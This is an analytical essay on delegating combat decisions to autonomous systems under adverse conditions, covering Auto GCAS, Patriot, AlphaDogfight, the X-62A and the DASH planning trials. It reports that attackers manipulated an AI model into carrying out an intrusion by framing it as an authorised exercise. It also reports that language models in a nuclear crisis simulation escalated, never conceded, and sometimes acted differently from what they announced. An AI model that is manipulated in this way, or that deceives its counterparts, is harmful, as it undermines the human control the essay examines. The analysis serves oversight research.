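Auto GCAS, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter, is perhaps the clearest public case of a critical event that takes control away from a person. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, the software predicts the aircraft's path from satellite positioning and altitude, and compares the path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot, and if the pilot does nothing, it takes over. At the last instant, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) adds that the system gives control back once the aircraft is out of danger.

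The developers had to decide how much a pilot could override the system during the manoeuvre. In flight tests, a 0.3-second override used up hundreds of feet of extra height. They therefore blocked the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during the manoeuvre, but kept a switch on the control stick that turns the whole system off.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. One of the pilots was a foreign trainee who lost consciousness while flying with the Arizona Air National Guard in 2016. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* reports that the trainee's aircraft avoided the ground by itself.

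Auto GCAS works under easier conditions than a robot in a losing fight would. The ground stays where the map shows it and cannot deceive the system. Almost every pilot wants to avoid hitting it, so the system does not have to weigh competing aims. Because the software waits until the last instant, a pilot who was able to act would usually have done so already. A mistaken pull-up usually causes only a few seconds of unwanted flying. At the junction, by contrast, the attackers hide and jam, withdrawal may be the wrong choice, and no calculation can show how long the position can hold.

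### Standing grants

A standing grant of authority lets a machine make choices within limits for as long as those limits apply. Work describes several American weapons of this kind. They search only a set area for a set time, and attack only classes of target whose signatures their designers have stored in a library.

CAPTOR, which the Navy fielded in 1979, was a torpedo in a capsule anchored to the deep ocean floor. Once a crew had placed and activated it, its sonar ignored surface ships and listened for enemy submarines, and the weapon could release its torpedo without further human approval. Work rates the risk of a mistaken attack as extremely low because there were no civilian submarines to hit and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were.

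A moving target makes the limits on a machine's authority harder to set. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. A ship at 30 knots can cover 7.5 nautical miles in 15 minutes, so the missile would have to search about 177 square nautical miles. After 30 minutes, the radius has doubled and the area has quadrupled to about 707 square nautical miles. The longer the missile's authority lasts, the more likely it is to find a ship that its commander never had in mind.

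The Pentagon cancelled LOCAAS, a small weapon for hunting mobile missile launchers, because defence leaders judged the risk of unintended attacks too high, especially as the area or duration of the search grew. The weapon had passed its tests and could fly out 70 miles and search 62 square miles. The 2012 directive required weapons to finish within the time their commander intended or "terminate engagements or seek additional human operator input". A radio link would have met that requirement, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to jam.

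Oktenli's account of authority conflicts with Work's on this point. Work argues that a deliberate human decision to launch a lawful attack is sufficient judgement, and that the weapon may then complete the attack within its limits without further oversight. Work gives the example of an air-dropped dispenser that releases 40 small warheads, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds. Supervising each warhead would take 40 people. Work seems right about this case, because the commander has seen the group of vehicles and chosen to attack it. The argument is weaker when the commander has approved only a category of target and will not know for hours what the weapon found.

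Limits on place and time work well for movement. A lieutenant can allow a robot to go anywhere on the near side of a bridge until six in the morning. Limits on target type have no obvious equivalent when the robot is deciding whether to leave. The lieutenant would instead have to list who depends on the robot, and that list changes during the night. An ammunition carrier might be free to leave at midnight but essential an hour later.

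### How reliable the trigger can be

"The odds favour the enemy" is a much vaguer condition than a missile crossing a line. To test for it, a robot has to count attackers it cannot fully see, compare them with defenders it may have lost contact with, and guess at reinforcements on both sides. Lanchester's square law magnifies counting errors because it makes a force's strength proportional to the square of its numbers. If two robots report the same vehicles from different angles and the software counts them all twice, the enemy appears to have four times its real strength.

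Jamming distorts the count further. A robot that has lost contact with the other eleven and the thirty soldiers may calculate the odds as if it were alone against everything its camera shows. All twelve could make the same calculation at once, even if their position was holding.

An enemy can deliberately create the condition that passes authority to the machine, by jamming the radio or using decoys to fake a large attack. The results depend on the machine's design.

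| Design | If the enemy jams the link | If the enemy fakes a large attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mode switched on beforehand | The machine carries on and nobody can switch it off | It may fire at decoys |
| Action unless vetoed | No veto can arrive, so the machine acts | It proposes more actions than people can check |
| Lost-link rule | The handover happens when the enemy chooses | Nothing changes |
| Critical event | The machine judges from its own sensors | The handover happens without good cause |
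| Standing grant | The machine continues until a limit stops it | It may spend its ammunition on decoys |

If robots are programmed to drive home when they lose their link to the commander, an enemy can clear the road by jamming the link, without firing a shot. If they are programmed to fight on, jamming removes human supervision, which could suit an enemy who expects the robots to hit civilians or each other. An enemy can also delay the robots' reaction until it is too late by keeping most of its force out of sight.

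Even without deception, most of the alarms can be false because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a force is being overwhelmed in 1 hour out of every 1,000, and an alarm detects 99 percent of those hours but also sounds in 1 percent of the others. In 100,000 hours, it sounds in 99 of the 100 emergency hours and 999 of the 99,900 ordinary ones. Of those 1,098 alarms, 99 are correct, or about 9 percent.

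Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made the same point about cars. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive detector with few false alarms will mostly warn of crashes that would not have happened. People then start ignoring the warnings. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes this "cry-wolf effect", and adds that designing a system to miss very few rare hazards increases false alarms further. A thousand hours is about six weeks, so the soldiers at the junction would hear a false alarm roughly every four days, and might well turn the system off. A robot that acts on the alarm by itself will not start ignoring it in the same way, and would take over wrongly ten times for each time it was right.

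By the same arithmetic, cutting false alarms from 1 percent to 0.1 percent makes the alarm right about half the time. Using the alarm only when an attack is likely helps more. If the force is being overwhelmed in one hour out of ten, the alarm is right about 92 percent of the time, even with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. This is a good reason to combine designs, and to let the critical event transfer authority only after a person has armed the system for the night.

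Adding a second alarm of the same quality and requiring both to sound also helps, if their errors are independent. If a real emergency again occurs in 1 hour in 1,000, then when both alarms sound, the emergency is real about 91 percent of the time. But if one false alarm in five has a cause that triggers both, such as fog or a decoy, the figure drops to about a third, and an enemy would look for such causes.

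The accuracy the alarm needs depends on the action it triggers. If 9 percent of alarms are correct, a handover is worth making only if a correct one does more than ten times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. Waking the sergeant easily meets that standard. Letting the robots fire freely probably does not, and abandoning the junction almost certainly does not.

### Checking permission while the machine operates

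All five designs rely on the machine to apply its own limits. Oktenli's Modern War Institute article instead proposes "runtime authority governance", in which a separate mechanism checks each action just before the machine takes it. The article's main evidence comes from computer security. In November 2025 an AI developer disclosed that attackers linked to a state had tricked its model into treating their operation as an authorised defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of an intrusion against roughly thirty organisations. Oktenli concludes that safeguards inside a model have the same weaknesses as the model, so an enemy who can manipulate how it interprets its situation can also change which actions it treats as permitted.

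The proposed check sits outside the AI system, ideally tied to hardware that the system does not control. Before a high-stakes action, the machine must pause for a limited time to await authorisation. If none arrives, it aborts, whereas under a veto arrangement it would proceed unless a person objected. The machine's freedom to act depends on the stakes. It might collect more sensor data or change position by itself, but a strike near protected civilian buildings would need a person's explicit approval. In each case, the machine acts, hands the decision to a human, holds, or aborts.

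This check would deal with a machine that has been manipulated into disregarding its orders, but it is less clear that it would deal with one that has been shown a decoy. If the check uses the robot's own camera and position signal to determine whether a target is near a hospital, an enemy can feed it false information through either one. An independent map or sensor would help, but would add weight and expense.

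Aborting by default also puts a force under jamming at a disadvantage. The robots at the junction could not fire when they needed human approval, and an enemy who knew this would jam them before attacking. Oktenli accepts delay for irreversible actions, which seems right for strikes near civilians. But the article treats repositioning as low-stakes, and for a losing force it often isn't. Once the robots have left the road, the enemy may hold it before anyone can send them back.

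Oktenli also warns that harmless steps can add up to a harmful result, which a control that examines each step alone will miss. Grading actions by what they touch only partly solves this problem. If each of the twelve robots has permission to move 100 metres to better cover, every move can pass the check and the junction can still end up empty. To prevent this, the check would have to account for the other robots' positions, perhaps through a rule that at least six must stay. Under jamming, a robot could not reliably follow that rule because it could not tell how many others remained.

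The article reports no trials and presents the idea as a requirement that many designs could meet. Its other proposals for meeting that requirement are mostly institutional. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to develop standard ways of assessing AI models, though an assessment before fielding is different from a check during a fight. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, calls for an updated directive on autonomous weapons and for doctrine with "enforceable human authority".

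A runtime check would at least improve the last part of the handover, which is informing people of the robot's decisions. Oktenli wants a record that can be reviewed later. With the radio jammed, nobody can learn of a decision when it happens, but the lieutenant could find out the next morning which condition the robot's software had classed as met, which actions it had proposed, and which of them the check had blocked. The check can only allow or block what the software proposes, so the defence of the junction still depends on how good those proposals are.

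## How machines make tactical decisions, and what they do when losing

A robot that has lost its radio link still has to turn camera images, a map and its orders into one action. Designers use four main methods to build the software for this: written rules, a search through possible futures, reinforcement learning in a simulator, or a language model. Each can work well in the conditions its designers planned for, but a losing force is often outside those conditions because few people plan in detail for defeat.

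### From a situation to a choice

Scripted rules pair a condition with an action, such as falling back when the radio has been silent for two minutes and attackers have crossed the stream. Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, call the simplest form "reactive", because a pattern in the sensor data triggers a behaviour directly and the robot keeps no model of its surroundings. A person can also pick a "play", a prewritten set of coordinated actions, and adjust it before the robots carry it out. An officer can read the rules in advance and see roughly what the robots will do. If no rule matches the situation, the robot follows a default, which may be to sit still. A false match is more dangerous, as when villagers flee across the stream and the robot treats them as attackers.

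A search planner keeps a model of the fight. It simulates what each action might lead to, including the enemy's replies, scores the outcomes, and picks the action that scores best. The number of possibilities grows very quickly. If each of twelve robots can take any of five actions, there are about 244 million combinations for a single step, so the planner has to ignore most of them or divide up the problem. Young and Kott discuss a design in which a chief robot does the planning and assigns tasks, such as patrolling the second floor. In their example, three to five small robots guard a cleared building with a few fixed sensors so that the soldiers can move on.

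Search can produce a good answer to a situation nobody has seen before, provided the model includes the relevant parts of that situation. If a second enemy column is behind the hill but not in the model, it will not appear in any of the simulated futures. Ordinary things can be missing too, as when a soldier tells the robots to watch "a shed in the back" that is not yet on their map.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself towards the actions that led to more reward. The result is a policy, π, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[Σ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at time t. Many methods add a bonus for varied behaviour so that the program keeps exploring. Training can take weeks, but the finished policy responds in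 a fraction of a second. It still produces an action in a situation unlike any in its training, and the basic method does not flag that action as a guess.

A language model takes a written description and writes a plan, using patterns it learned from an enormous amount of text. It can accept a commander's intent as the commander wrote it, which none of the other methods can do easily, and it can respond to events that no programmer listed. But a fluent plan can contain a serious mistake, and rewording the problem can change the answer.

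Real systems mix these methods. Most of the robot teams in Young and Kott's survey combined planning with reactive behaviour. A language model could also choose the plan while a trained policy drives the robot.

### The simulated dogfights of 2020

The best-documented test of reinforcement learning in combat is now six years old. DARPA gave eight teams less than a year to train programs that could fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the entry from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the other programs and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reported that the pilot had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. According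 to the Center for Public Integrity, the pilot never fired a shot. Against other programs, Heron's "hyper-aggressive" entry scored 213 kills and lost its own aircraft 16 times.

The runner-up, from Lockheed Martin, also beat a graduate of the course 5–0. Its designers described how it worked in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021). They separately trained three policies that each set the stick, rudder and throttle 50 times a second, and a fourth policy chose among them 10 times a second. One of the three was for getting behind the opponent and staying there. The other two were for shooting, and the team called them "aggressive" and "conservative".

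The aggressive and conservative shooter policies differed only in their rewards. The aggressive policy's reward for having the opponent in its sights had a weight of 4 at 1,000 feet, falling to 2 at 2,900 feet, while the conservative policy's weight was 3 at every distance. The penalties for being in the opponent's sights differed in a similar way. With these small differences, the aggressive policy learned to take the most damaging shots even when they left it open to a counter-move, and the conservative policy learned to keep a safe scoring position. Which policy did better depended on the opponent and on who started with the advantage.

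Both shooters started half of their training fights with the opponent in a position to shoot them. They learned to evade, but they were never rewarded for breaking off and flying home, so the trials provide little evidence about whether such a program would retreat when it should.

The simulator also gave each program the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft. A weapons school graduate pointed out in Aviation Today (2020) that this never happens in combat. The programs had not yet learned to follow safety guidelines, according to Defense News (2024). Pope and colleagues found that moving their program to a different type of graphics processor could turn a win into a loss. The two processors gave answers that differed by about one part in a million, probably because they rounded numbers differently, and at 50 decisions a second the differences built up. The team fixed this by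 cutting off the extra decimal places. No battlefield camera is accurate to one part in a million, so a policy that sensitive would need training with realistic errors before anyone relied on it.

### Flights in a real aircraft

The US Air Force has since put such programs in control of the X-62A, a modified F-16. Safety pilots aboard can switch the AI off. In December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, AI programs flew it 12 times against simulated opponents, some at long range and some in dogfights. In 2023 it flew against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and says the two aircraft passed within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force sat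 in the front seat for several more dogfights.

These flights answered the objection that the programs ignored safety, at least for one aircraft over a test range. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* noted that the Air Force has not disclosed who won, so it remains unclear how well the programs fight.

Tests in 2026 addressed two other weaknesses of the 2020 trials. In February, student test pilots flight-tested a program that had learned to evade missiles in simulation. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports more than 100 test points and good transfer of the skill to the real aircraft. When the program did something unexpected, engineers could reproduce it in the simulator and send a correction within hours. In April, the X-62A flew towards a live target using data from its own infrared sensor, whereas the 2020 programs had been given the target's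 position. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

Evading a missile is perhaps the test closest to a losing position, since the aircraft is under attack and has seconds to respond. It is still easy in one respect, because everyone agrees that the aircraft should avoid the missile, so the program doesn't have to decide what is worth losing.

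### Machine plans against human plans

The Air Force's DASH experiments come closer to the work of a tactical headquarters. They compare software with trained staff at producing "courses of action", which are proposed plans for using particular aircraft, weapons and sensors against a problem. The Air Force ran three of these experiments in 2025. It said that in the first, AI made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

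In the second, people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times the rate, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But a general working on the programme said that not all of the machine plans were viable, and that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Air University, the Air Force's education command, said the software was about as accurate as people. It added that in one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. The general and Air University can both be right if the human plans also had many errors.

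Checking machine plans for subtle errors uses up much of the gain in speed. Suppose an officer needs one minute to check each plan. Ten plans then take just over ten minutes, and the speed advantage over the human planners falls from 400-fold to about fivefold. That is still useful, but only to a force with an officer free to do the checking.

In the third experiment, military staff from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes over their plans, and evaluators judged 48 percent of the plans viable and tactically valid. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took less than a minute, and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable. Some of the tasks were to help forces in trouble, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship that was drifting or finding somewhere to land aircraft whose base had been damaged.

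Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives several reasons for caution, mostly from the colonel in charge. The organisers had taken the staff outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing, and people forgot material that the software retained. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted every narrative into a form its software could use. Producing courses of action is one of 13 steps in making an executable plan, and none of the tools was ready for operational use.

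The 97 percent figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48 percent is for the human staff as a whole, and the best human team would presumably have done better. Still, the gap is large. The test's unfairness to the human planners was partly realistic, because a losing force does face unfamiliar problems under time pressure. The prepared data was less realistic, since nobody will prepare data for a robot at the junction.

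Even a 97 percent viability rate is risky if a robot acts on plans that nobody checks. If it makes 20 such decisions in a night, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 plans are viable is about 54 percent. "Viable" means only that a plan could work, and neither account mentions anyone testing the plans against an opponent.

The 2026 experiments have been harder to score. One combined tools from several companies. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* quotes an Air Force captain as saying that a team could now finish five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that a single task had taken a week earlier, but the release gives no accuracy figures. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that in July the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario and set problems with "no perfect answer". Those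 problems are much more like the decision to give up a road junction, but they are also harder to mark, and the Air Force's account does not compare human and machine results.

### Whether to hold or withdraw

When no option is perfect, the choice depends on the machine's objective. Suppose 100 robots are defending a position. If they withdraw now, 60 will survive and the enemy will take the position. If they fight on, they have a 20 percent chance of holding it with all 100 intact; otherwise the enemy will take the position and none will survive.

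| What the machine values | Score for withdrawing | Score for fighting on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving robots only | 60 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | Withdraw |
| Holding the position only | 0 | 0.2 | Fight |
| Both, with the position worth 100 robots | 60 | 0.2 × (100 + 100) = 40 | Withdraw |
| Both, with the position worth 300 robots | 60 | 0.2 × (100 + 300) = 80 | Fight |

If V is the value of the position, measured in robots, and p is the chance of holding it, a machine that weighs both should fight when p(100 + V) is greater than 60. If p is 20 percent, V must be more than 200. All the machines in the table have the same information and calculate correctly, yet they reach different decisions. Project Alpha's force that fights to the last machine has the objective in the second row, whether or not its designers meant to choose it.

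The estimate of p matters nearly as much. If p is 15 percent, the position must be worth more than 300 robots, and if p is 30 percent, more than 100. A robot with too little information could easily misjudge p by that much.

The way the machine counts its own force can also change its decision. By Lanchester's square law, 100 robots have a fighting strength of 10,000 and 60 have 3,600. Suppose the position is worth as much as another force of 100. If the machine counts robots, it withdraws, as in the third row. If it counts strength, it fights, because fighting on scores 0.2 × 20,000, or 4,000, and withdrawing scores 3,600. A programmer might choose between these two measures without realising that the choice is a tactical decision.

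Where the objective is stored depends on the kind of software. With scripted rules, the author has chosen in advance what the robot should do. A search planner's objective is in its scoring formula, and a learned policy's comes from the reward used in training. A language model's objective comes partly from its instructions and partly from training that the army using it may know little about. Designers also have to measure the objective somehow, and the measure may not match the aim. If software counts a junction as held while any robot is within 50 metres of it, a single robot hiding in a nearby ditch is enough to meet that test. Pope and colleagues guarded against a similar problem. They rewarded their program for closing on an opponent from behind, but reduced the reward at short range so that it would not learn to fly straight past.

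Hard limits can override the objective. In the example, a rule that at least 50 robots must survive would force a withdrawal however valuable the position was, because fighting on brings an 80 percent chance of losing them all. *The Missing Pieces of NATO's Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* (Anderson, 2025) notes that NATO's rules of engagement already include measurable limits of this general kind, such as geographic safe zones, lists of sensitive targets and safe-distance charts. According to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the X-62A tests of April 2026 included safety rules to stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits its users had set. A map boundary is easy to write as a limit, but the value of the junction is harder to specify because only the lieutenant or someone higher can set it, and it may change during the night.

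### Language models in losing positions

A language model can produce an answer from a description alone, without being given a number for the junction, so it is important to know what such models tend to do when they are losing. The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a simulated nuclear crisis. They played 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

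The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even the most minimal. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of choices. When the models pulled back, they used less violence but conceded nothing.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most with circumstances. Excluding games against itself, it lost all four games without a deadline, usually by staying restrained while its opponent escalated. With a deadline, it won six of eight. On Payne's scale, tactical nuclear use begins at 450 and all-out war is 1,000. The median of GPT-5.2's highest moves was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one.

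In one game, GPT-5.2 was relatively restrained for 18 turns, then chose a nuclear campaign against military targets (rated 725). The simulation includes random accidents that make some nuclear actions more extreme than the player intended, and one accident turned this campaign into all-out war. Another accident caused GPT-5.2's only other all-out war, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

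Payne suspects that safety training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome, but notes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. The arithmetic of the hold-or-withdraw example offers a simpler explanation for part of the change. A losing position will be worth nothing when the deadline passes, like withdrawing in the table's second row, so any gamble looks better than waiting.

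The game's scoring also helps explain the missing concessions. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ended the game. A model that conceded would usually lose ground, and the record of earlier turns available to the models showed this. To some extent, refusing to concede was good play. The scoring can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5.2 often lost through restraint. In a 40-turn game against itself, one side slowly lost territory throughout and neither conceded nor went beyond nuclear signalling.

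Payne summarises two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario, and found that the models were more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

These results can't be used to estimate how often a robot would refuse to leave a road junction. National leaders in a crisis bargain over reputation, and a concession may invite further demands, but a robot that moves back 300 metres to better cover makes no such concession. Payne's game has no terrain, ammunition or faulty cameras, and 21 games are too few for firm percentages. The deadlines were also part of particular scenarios, so their effect can't be separated from that of the scenarios' other features. All three models have since had successors,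 which may behave differently.

The result about framing seems more likely to carry over, since it concerns how models respond to a description rather than nuclear weapons specifically. An order to hold the junction until six could produce quite different behaviour at half past five from an order to hold it for as long as it is useful. An army could test this fairly cheaply by running the same simulated fight many times, varying the wording of the order and allowing withdrawal without a scoring penalty.

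### Can a machine judge a losing fight?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case that machines could behave better than soldiers under this kind of pressure. A frightened soldier who is unsure about an approaching figure may shoot first, because waiting could be fatal. Arkin argued that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure the figure is hostile, even if waiting gets it destroyed. He also argued that anger and panic would not distort a robot's perception. He thought machines could eventually do better than people, though he did not expect them to be perfect.

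The argument is sound for a single expendable robot but weaker for an outnumbered force, where every robot that waits and is destroyed leaves the others worse off and perhaps leaves soldiers without cover. A commander who responds by telling the robots to preserve the force reintroduces the motive for self-protection in numerical form. To keep Arkin's advantage, a commander therefore has to choose to accept the loss of robots, which does the most harm when the force is losing.

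Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen made the opposing case in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2023. They argued that command depends on abduction, which means reasoning from incomplete evidence to the best explanation, whereas machine learning depends on induction, or generalising from past examples. Suppose the attackers at the junction suddenly stop shooting. If that meant a withdrawal in most past cases, a machine would predict a withdrawal, while a good lieutenant would wonder whether they were moving round the flank. Hunter and Bowen held that neither kind of reasoning can substitute for the other, in tactics or strategy, and that more data and computing power would not change this.

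Machines can now perform abduction in any ordinary sense of the word. AI coding tools routinely work back from a program's strange behaviour to the fault that best explains it, and Payne's models reasoned the same way about their opponents. One wrote that a rival's mismatched signals suggested "either deliberate deception or poor impulse control", and assumed deception because that was safer. Without a deadline, Claude's predictions of its opponent's next move were off by an average of only 85 points on a scale of about 1,000.

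Hunter and Bowen's worry has more support when it comes to whether the explanations are reliable. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had announced to poor self-control, whereas Payne reads it as a deliberate strategy. In the game that ended with the nuclear campaign, Gemini identified the mismatch between GPT-5.2's words and actions but forecast an all-out conventional mobilisation. The models could produce the right kind of explanation and still choose the wrong one when an opponent's behaviour changed. The DASH results don't settle this, because the 2025 problems mostly rewarded combining a large amount of known data and depended little on working out what an enemy was hiding.

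People make the same mistake. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers.

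Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions and never make them. Ramos writes that software that combined the sensor reports and flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistake, but that close combat on the ground is too chaotic and deceptive for a system that compares inputs with learned patterns. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where much less can confuse them. This matters for the evidence in this section because the X-62A flew in uncluttered sky, where Ramos would expect a machine to do well, and not in a setting like the junction.

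The firefight supports the conclusion less strongly than it first appears to. Experienced people with good equipment and several sources that agreed still misjudged the situation and fired. A machine with the same inputs would probably have fired too. To show that people make such decisions better, we would need to know how often people and machines each get them wrong, and nobody has published that comparison for ground combat.

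In the story, the mistake came to light through a panicked radio call, and Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own. A robot that fired on its own side while its radio was jammed would not receive such a call.

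## Whether people can step in, and how control returns to them

Ramos heard about the mistake over a working radio, understood the call at once and was ready to act on it. A veto over a robot depends on similar conditions. The person needs time to react before the robot finishes, information about what is happening, enough understanding of the robot to tell a good action from a bad one, a link that can carry the order to stop, and the willingness to overrule the robot.

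A veto works only if all five conditions hold at once. If each held nine times in ten, independently of the others, a veto would work about 59 percent of the time. If jamming left the link working only two times in ten, the figure would fall to 13 percent, and even perfect training could raise it to no more than 20 percent. In combat the conditions also tend to fail together, because a jammer that blocks the lieutenant's orders may also block the robot's pictures.

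| Disadvantage | What the supervisor loses first | What may last longer |
|---|---|---|
| Outnumbered | Attention, and so time for each decision | The link, and time to stop a slow action such as a withdrawal |
| Outpaced | Time | The link and the information, though both arrive too late to help |
| Cut off | The link and the information it carried | Understanding of the machine, and willingness to overrule it |

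People get their understanding and their willingness to step in mostly from training, and an enemy cannot jam either. But crews can lack both even when the odds are in their favor, as the US Army found in 2003.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In semi-automatic mode, the Army's Patriot air defence system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few other aircraft or objects are at risk. Patriot works much lower, among friendly and civilian aircraft. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, considered its software too brittle to identify them reliably.

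The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for people to direct each shot. The Army became very confident in automatic mode and then reduced the training and experience of its crews. Hawley had warned of trouble in an unpublished 1992 paper.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, two of Patriot's 11 engagements destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Patriot's software classed it as a missile that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. According to The Register (2004), the British findings were that a failure in the Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment was to blame, and that the American troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could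 have helped them identify the aircraft.

Commanders then tried to add a human check by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to hit, but the interceptor found a US Navy F/A-18 with its seeker and destroyed it.

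The tactical director had a working link and the authority to hold fire, but either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. The check that commanders had added after the first accident triggered the second. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what they were trained to do.

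Patriot operators had been trained to trust the machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes them as biased towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". This is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies. According to the paper, in some of the 2003 incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an attack on a track that the software had misidentified, so requiring approval for every shot would not have prevented those mistakes.

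Official reviews nevertheless favoured more human control. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance and concluded, according to SpaceNews, that the systems had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater part in choosing targets. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended manual operation, but acknowledged that Patriot had positively identified too few aircraft in earlier exercises. A bigger role for operators would help only if they knew about that weakness and had some other way to identify a target. Hawley argues that an automated system run by a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever its mode.

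Boredom makes this worse. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the Army's air defence chief, Michael Vane, worried about a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot crews. He described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at monitoring a machine that almost always works, and they lose the skills they would need to take over from it. Asking them to press a button more often does little to help. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical radiation machine that often halted with obscure error messages. Its operators got used to pressing a key to proceed, sometimes hundreds of times a day, and one repeatedly restarted the machine while it was giving a patient overdoses.

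After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, but a force under heavy attack could not count on such luck. Hawley accepts automatic operation in some cases. Operators who supervise too closely may be overwhelmed by a large salvo of missiles, and a high level of automation is then necessary.

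### A crew that misread a correct display

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all of the nearly 300 people aboard. The ship carried the Aegis combat system, and its crew was fighting Iranian patrol boats at the time. The crew concluded that the aircraft was flying at a fighter's speed and descending towards the ship, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, it was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor.

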